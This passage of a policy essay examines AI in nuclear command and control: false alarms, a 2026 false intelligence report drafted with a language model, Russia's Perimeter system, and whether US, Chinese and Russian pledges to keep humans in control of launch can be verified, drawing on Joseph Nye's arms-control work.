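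The design of the system matters as much as the psychology. In 1979 officers could check with the individual stations. If one program combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a fault in that program could corrupt what looked like two independent confirmations. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, who study nuclear policy, argued in 2024 that for reasons like this, a promise to keep a human in the loop is not enough by itself. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Jensen and colleagues also worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal.

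An incident from spring 2026 shows that a false report can set military planning in motion even when people are involved at every stage. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The account rests on unnamed sources and concerns ordinary intelligence, not nuclear command. It also doesn't establish that the analyst trusted the model too much.

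### What the nuclear powers use today

Secrecy makes it hard to say how far any of this applies to existing nuclear forces. The United States, the most open of the three largest nuclear powers, is modernising its NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would speed up analysis while a human would still make the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reports that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems and that safeguards are lagging behind. Cortino, in *IST at STRATCOM*, recounts discussing research on the subject with practitioners at Strategic Command's 2026 symposium. These sources show strong official interest and some adoption, but not which models are used where or how much weight officers give them.

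Less is publicly known about China. The Pentagon's annual reports describe Chinese work towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, a form of launch on warning. Such a posture would make the quality of Chinese warning software more important. These reports are an adversary's assessment. No public evidence shows that China lets AI decide on a launch.

Russia inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system known as the dead hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. It ran on fixed rules, not AI in the modern sense. The commander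 of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. It is unclear what condition it is in now and whether Russia has added AI to it.

Perimeter, also known as the "Dead Hand", has already been part of a nuclear threat of sorts. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the system during an exchange of insults online. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

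## Could the United States, China and Russia agree to keep humans in control of launch?

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024, in a single sentence, to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Russia has not joined them, and none of the three can check what the others' computers do. Nye's work on how the superpowers came to cooperate on nuclear weapons suggests that such a promise can still be worth having. But he never applied that work to AI in nuclear command, and parts of it fit the problem badly.

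### Learning apart, then together

Nye called this process nuclear learning. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), he argued that no overall set of rules governed the two countries' security relationship, but that rules did constrain them in particular parts of it. His 2011 article on cyber security explains that the two enemies came to hold similar beliefs long before they cooperated. Each government learned from its own weapons tests what a hydrogen bomb could do. Khrushchev recalled that he could not sleep for several days after learning the facts, and slept again once he had concluded that "we could never possibly use these weapons". It was 1985 before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. By then, Nye noted, the taboo on using the weapons was long established.

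Beliefs about command and control also converged as both governments went through false alarms and accidents. Nye traced three arrangements to worries about such events. The 1963 hotline gave the leaders a direct link after the Cuban crisis, when messages had taken hours. Under the 1971 accident measures agreement, each side promised to tell the other at once about certain events that could start a nuclear war, including unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement barred warships from mock attacks on each other, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and naval officers from the two sides met every year to review complaints.

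These arrangements gave governments a way to ask each other what was going on, but they did not cut arsenals or prevent false alarms. The NORAD false alarm of November 1979 came eight years after the accident agreement, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter within days to protest at the danger.

Nye thought governments often learn suddenly, after a crisis, but with automated launch the first crisis might be the war itself. He thought rivals could also learn without a crisis. Repeated dealings may show them that cooperation benefits both sides, and unofficial meetings of scientists and former officials can make later agreement easier. He also wanted military officers to take part in talks. Early in the arms talks of the 1970s, Soviet officers complained that the Americans kept discussing military secrets in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. By Nye's account,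 these discussions improved communication inside the Soviet government. He recommended including Chinese officers in talks about cyber conflict for the same reason, and the case is at least as strong for nuclear command, which officers run.

A 2021 Chinese position paper, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage global stability. The United States, Britain and France published their own commitments to human control the following year. These statements look like separate learning about AI, the first stage of Nye's sequence, although a position paper is weaker evidence of what a government believes than how it builds its forces.

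### Rules for things nobody can count

Nye was pessimistic about arms control for AI. In his 2021 review he observed that algorithms are harder to count than missiles, and in July 2024 he reported "little optimism" about it among the experts at Aspen. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's bases. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but they can't usefully count algorithms, since one program can run on any number of machines and copying it leaves no trace.

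Nye had already offered an answer to the same problem in cyber conflict. In October 2021, in *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs 'Drunken Party' Approach*, he accepted that a cyber treaty would be unverifiable, partly because a weapon and a harmless program may differ only in what the user intends. He proposed that Washington and Moscow instead make "unilateral statements about areas of self-restraint", work out rough rules of the road, and set up a standing consultation process for the resulting disputes. This did not require trust, since, as he wrote, "prudence can sometimes be more important than ideology". During the Cold War the two sides had expelled each other's captured spies instead of executing them, without any treaty, because both had spies to lose.

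A few months later, in Foreign Affairs' *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye addressed the objection that states break such rules. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace that Russia had helped write. That same month Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid and left about 225,000 people without electricity. Nye replied that violations weaken a norm but don't make it irrelevant, because other states can still use it to hold the violator to account and find allies for a response. He also counselled patience, noting that the first big nuclear agreements took about two decades.

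All of this concerned cyber conflict, mainly with Russia, though the 2011 article also included China. Extending it to nuclear launch is an inference. If it were extended, each government would declare that none of its systems can send a launch order without a deliberate human act. The rules of the road might include staying out of each other's warning networks and quickly reporting any false alarms caused by software. Officers from the warning centres could meet every year to consult, as the naval officers did.

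Extending Nye's cyber policy to nuclear launch is awkward in two ways. First, he compared the policy to telling the hosts of a drunken party that you will call the police if the noise gets too loud, since the aim is to lower the volume, not to stop the music. Even one unauthorised nuclear launch would be intolerable, so the rule would have to apply earlier, to building or switching on such a system, while there is still time to object. Second, the victim of a cyberattack usually notices the damage sooner or later, whereas a launch program might go undetected for years.

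### One forbidden function

A pledge to keep humans in control of launch would restrict countries much less than a general limit on AI. A general limit would have to cover chips, data centres and software with thousands of civilian uses, and each country would have to give up advantages it badly wants. The pledge rules out one function at one point in the command system, so a government could keep it while using AI for detection, maintenance or communications.

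An agreement to keep humans in control of launch would still be hard to verify. An inspector might visit a launch centre and find two officers with two keys, but not know whether a program could bypass them. A software update could also add a bypass the morning after the inspection. No nuclear power will show a rival the code, because anyone who understands a command system well enough to certify it may also understand how to disable it. Even an honest government could technically keep the promise while its officers merely approve what a machine recommends.

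The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad political principle that humans authorize any launch into operational safeguards. Some safeguards would be easier to discuss than to inspect. For example, governments could compare how many independent sensors must give the same warning before an alarm reaches a leader, or which steps a person has to carry out, without handing over any software.

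### What governments have promised

The Western nuclear powers began with statements of their own, much as Nye's method would suggest. In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The next month the United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment to human control in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, and in October the Biden administration repeated it in its review of nuclear policy.

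Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Nye's co-editor on the 1985 book, made a more ambitious proposal in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an October 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. They wanted the American and Chinese leaders to discuss the dangers of AI as a whole in private, advised by scientists from both countries, and suggested that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might eventually follow. Nye also believed nuclear history offered lessons, but he expected less from formal control and tended to start with narrower agreements. Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in November 2023, and the two governments held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. That month Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. China did so in Lima on 16 November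 2024, but Russia did not.

| Date | Who | Wording | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Advice to leaders as well as launch |
| October 2022 | United States | "a human 'in the loop'" for the same kinds of action | National policy under Biden |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
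| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | A statement of policy in law |
| September 2026 | China, after a summit in Washington | "AI must be kept under human control" | All AI, with no mention of nuclear weapons |

The promise became narrower as more countries made it. The 2022 wording covers actions critical to *informing* a decision, which on a natural reading includes early warning and the analysis that reaches a president. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so it would permit AI advice to leaders, a use on which Nye left no view.

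The American law, part of the defence authorisation act for 2025, has a similar gap. Its provision that AI should not compromise the checking of messages from commanders is useful, but the law sets out a policy without creating a penalty. A stricter 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

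Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. This implies that a human will decide, but it does not commit Russia to any limits on AI, and Russia has generally resisted new international rules on autonomous weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. The United States, Britain and France had volunteered a commitment on much the same concern in 2022. A likely reason for the opposition is that nuclear powers do not want states without nuclear weapons to write rules for their command systems, especially rules that cover more than the launch decision.

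### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the superpower model of arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers, and describes the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons as more promising. It also notes that governments have readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce them.

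Trump and Xi met three times between the spring and November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit in September ended without a formal agreement on AI. But the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lonergan points out that these measures have no enforcement or verification and will not slow either country's AI. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Nye's hotline is also a measure of this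 kind.

On 20 November Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the Lima sentence, since it would cover a large conventional attack. It may also be weaker, because a person can be *involved* in a decision without controlling it, and because Bessent was on television describing the leaders' conversation, not reading out an agreed text.

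The day before, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a short joint statement, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev formula about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but did not mention AI. The formula alone is little comfort, because Russia had also endorsed it in January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The dialogue could matter more, because the three governments could raise launch authority there. Russia could use it to match the Lima sentence without signing a treaty or letting inspectors into its bunkers.

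### Would they keep the promise?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank long sceptical of arms control, argued against such an agreement in July 2026. It said that the logic of arms control does not fit AI, and that America's rivals would not comply. AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon whose numbers can be capped. If compliance cannot be observed, an agreement may bind only the side whose courts, legislators and journalists would expose a breach.

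Nye had conceded much of this himself. In 2011 he warned that cyber treaties could put "legalistic cultures like the United States" at a disadvantage, and that declarations of no first use might restrain closed societies less than open ones. Anyone who uses his work to defend a pledge to keep humans in control of launch has to explain why it would not have the same weaknesses.

The best explanation is that a country would gain so little by cheating. The United States might regret keeping to a warhead limit that Russia secretly exceeded. But if Russia secretly let a computer launch its missiles, the United States would be in more danger and would not be safer for having done the same. An American president with secure submarines has good reason to keep control of launch whatever Moscow does. Prudence is the main motive here, as it was in Nye's example of the spies.

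The theory of repeated games, which Nye used in his 2021 article, shows that the less a government stands to gain by cheating, the less verification an agreement needs. Suppose two governments each get 3 points a year while both keep a promise, and 1 point a year if both break it. A government that cheats while its rival keeps the promise gets *T* points a year until the rival finds out and stops cooperating for good. If each government values next year's points at nine-tenths of this year's, keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 points in all. With a yearly chance *q* of discovery, cheating is worth (*T* + 9*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*). Keeping the promise is therefore worth more whenever *q* is above (*T* − 3)/18. If *T* is 5, the chance of discovery must exceed 11 percent a year, but if *T* is 3.1, 0.6 percent is enough. These figures are invented, but the relationship is general.

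The model makes the pledge look stronger than it is in one respect. In the model, each side punishes cheating by cheating in return, but no sane government would respond to Russia giving a computer control of launch by doing the same. The penalty would have to be something else, perhaps sanctions or the loss of another agreement, but Nye admitted in 2021 that Washington had not responded strongly to cyberattacks from Russia.

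Perry World House offers a partial answer to whether diplomacy can keep up with the technology. The speed that matters is how fast armed forces adopt AI, and they adopt it slowly enough that an agreement made now would deal with capabilities that will still be changing for years. Because companies build much of the technology, some of the standards for testing it are already public and so easier to cite in an agreement than the details of a secret programme. A rule about who may order a launch should remain useful for even longer, since it does not depend on which model a government buys.

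A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike is the least likely to comply. If it wants a machine to make its threats more believable, it must tell its enemies about the machine, which would publicly break the pledge. But a system meant only to guarantee retaliation can stay secret, as the Soviet Perimeter system did for years, and a pledge would do little to reveal a modern version that had no duty officer.
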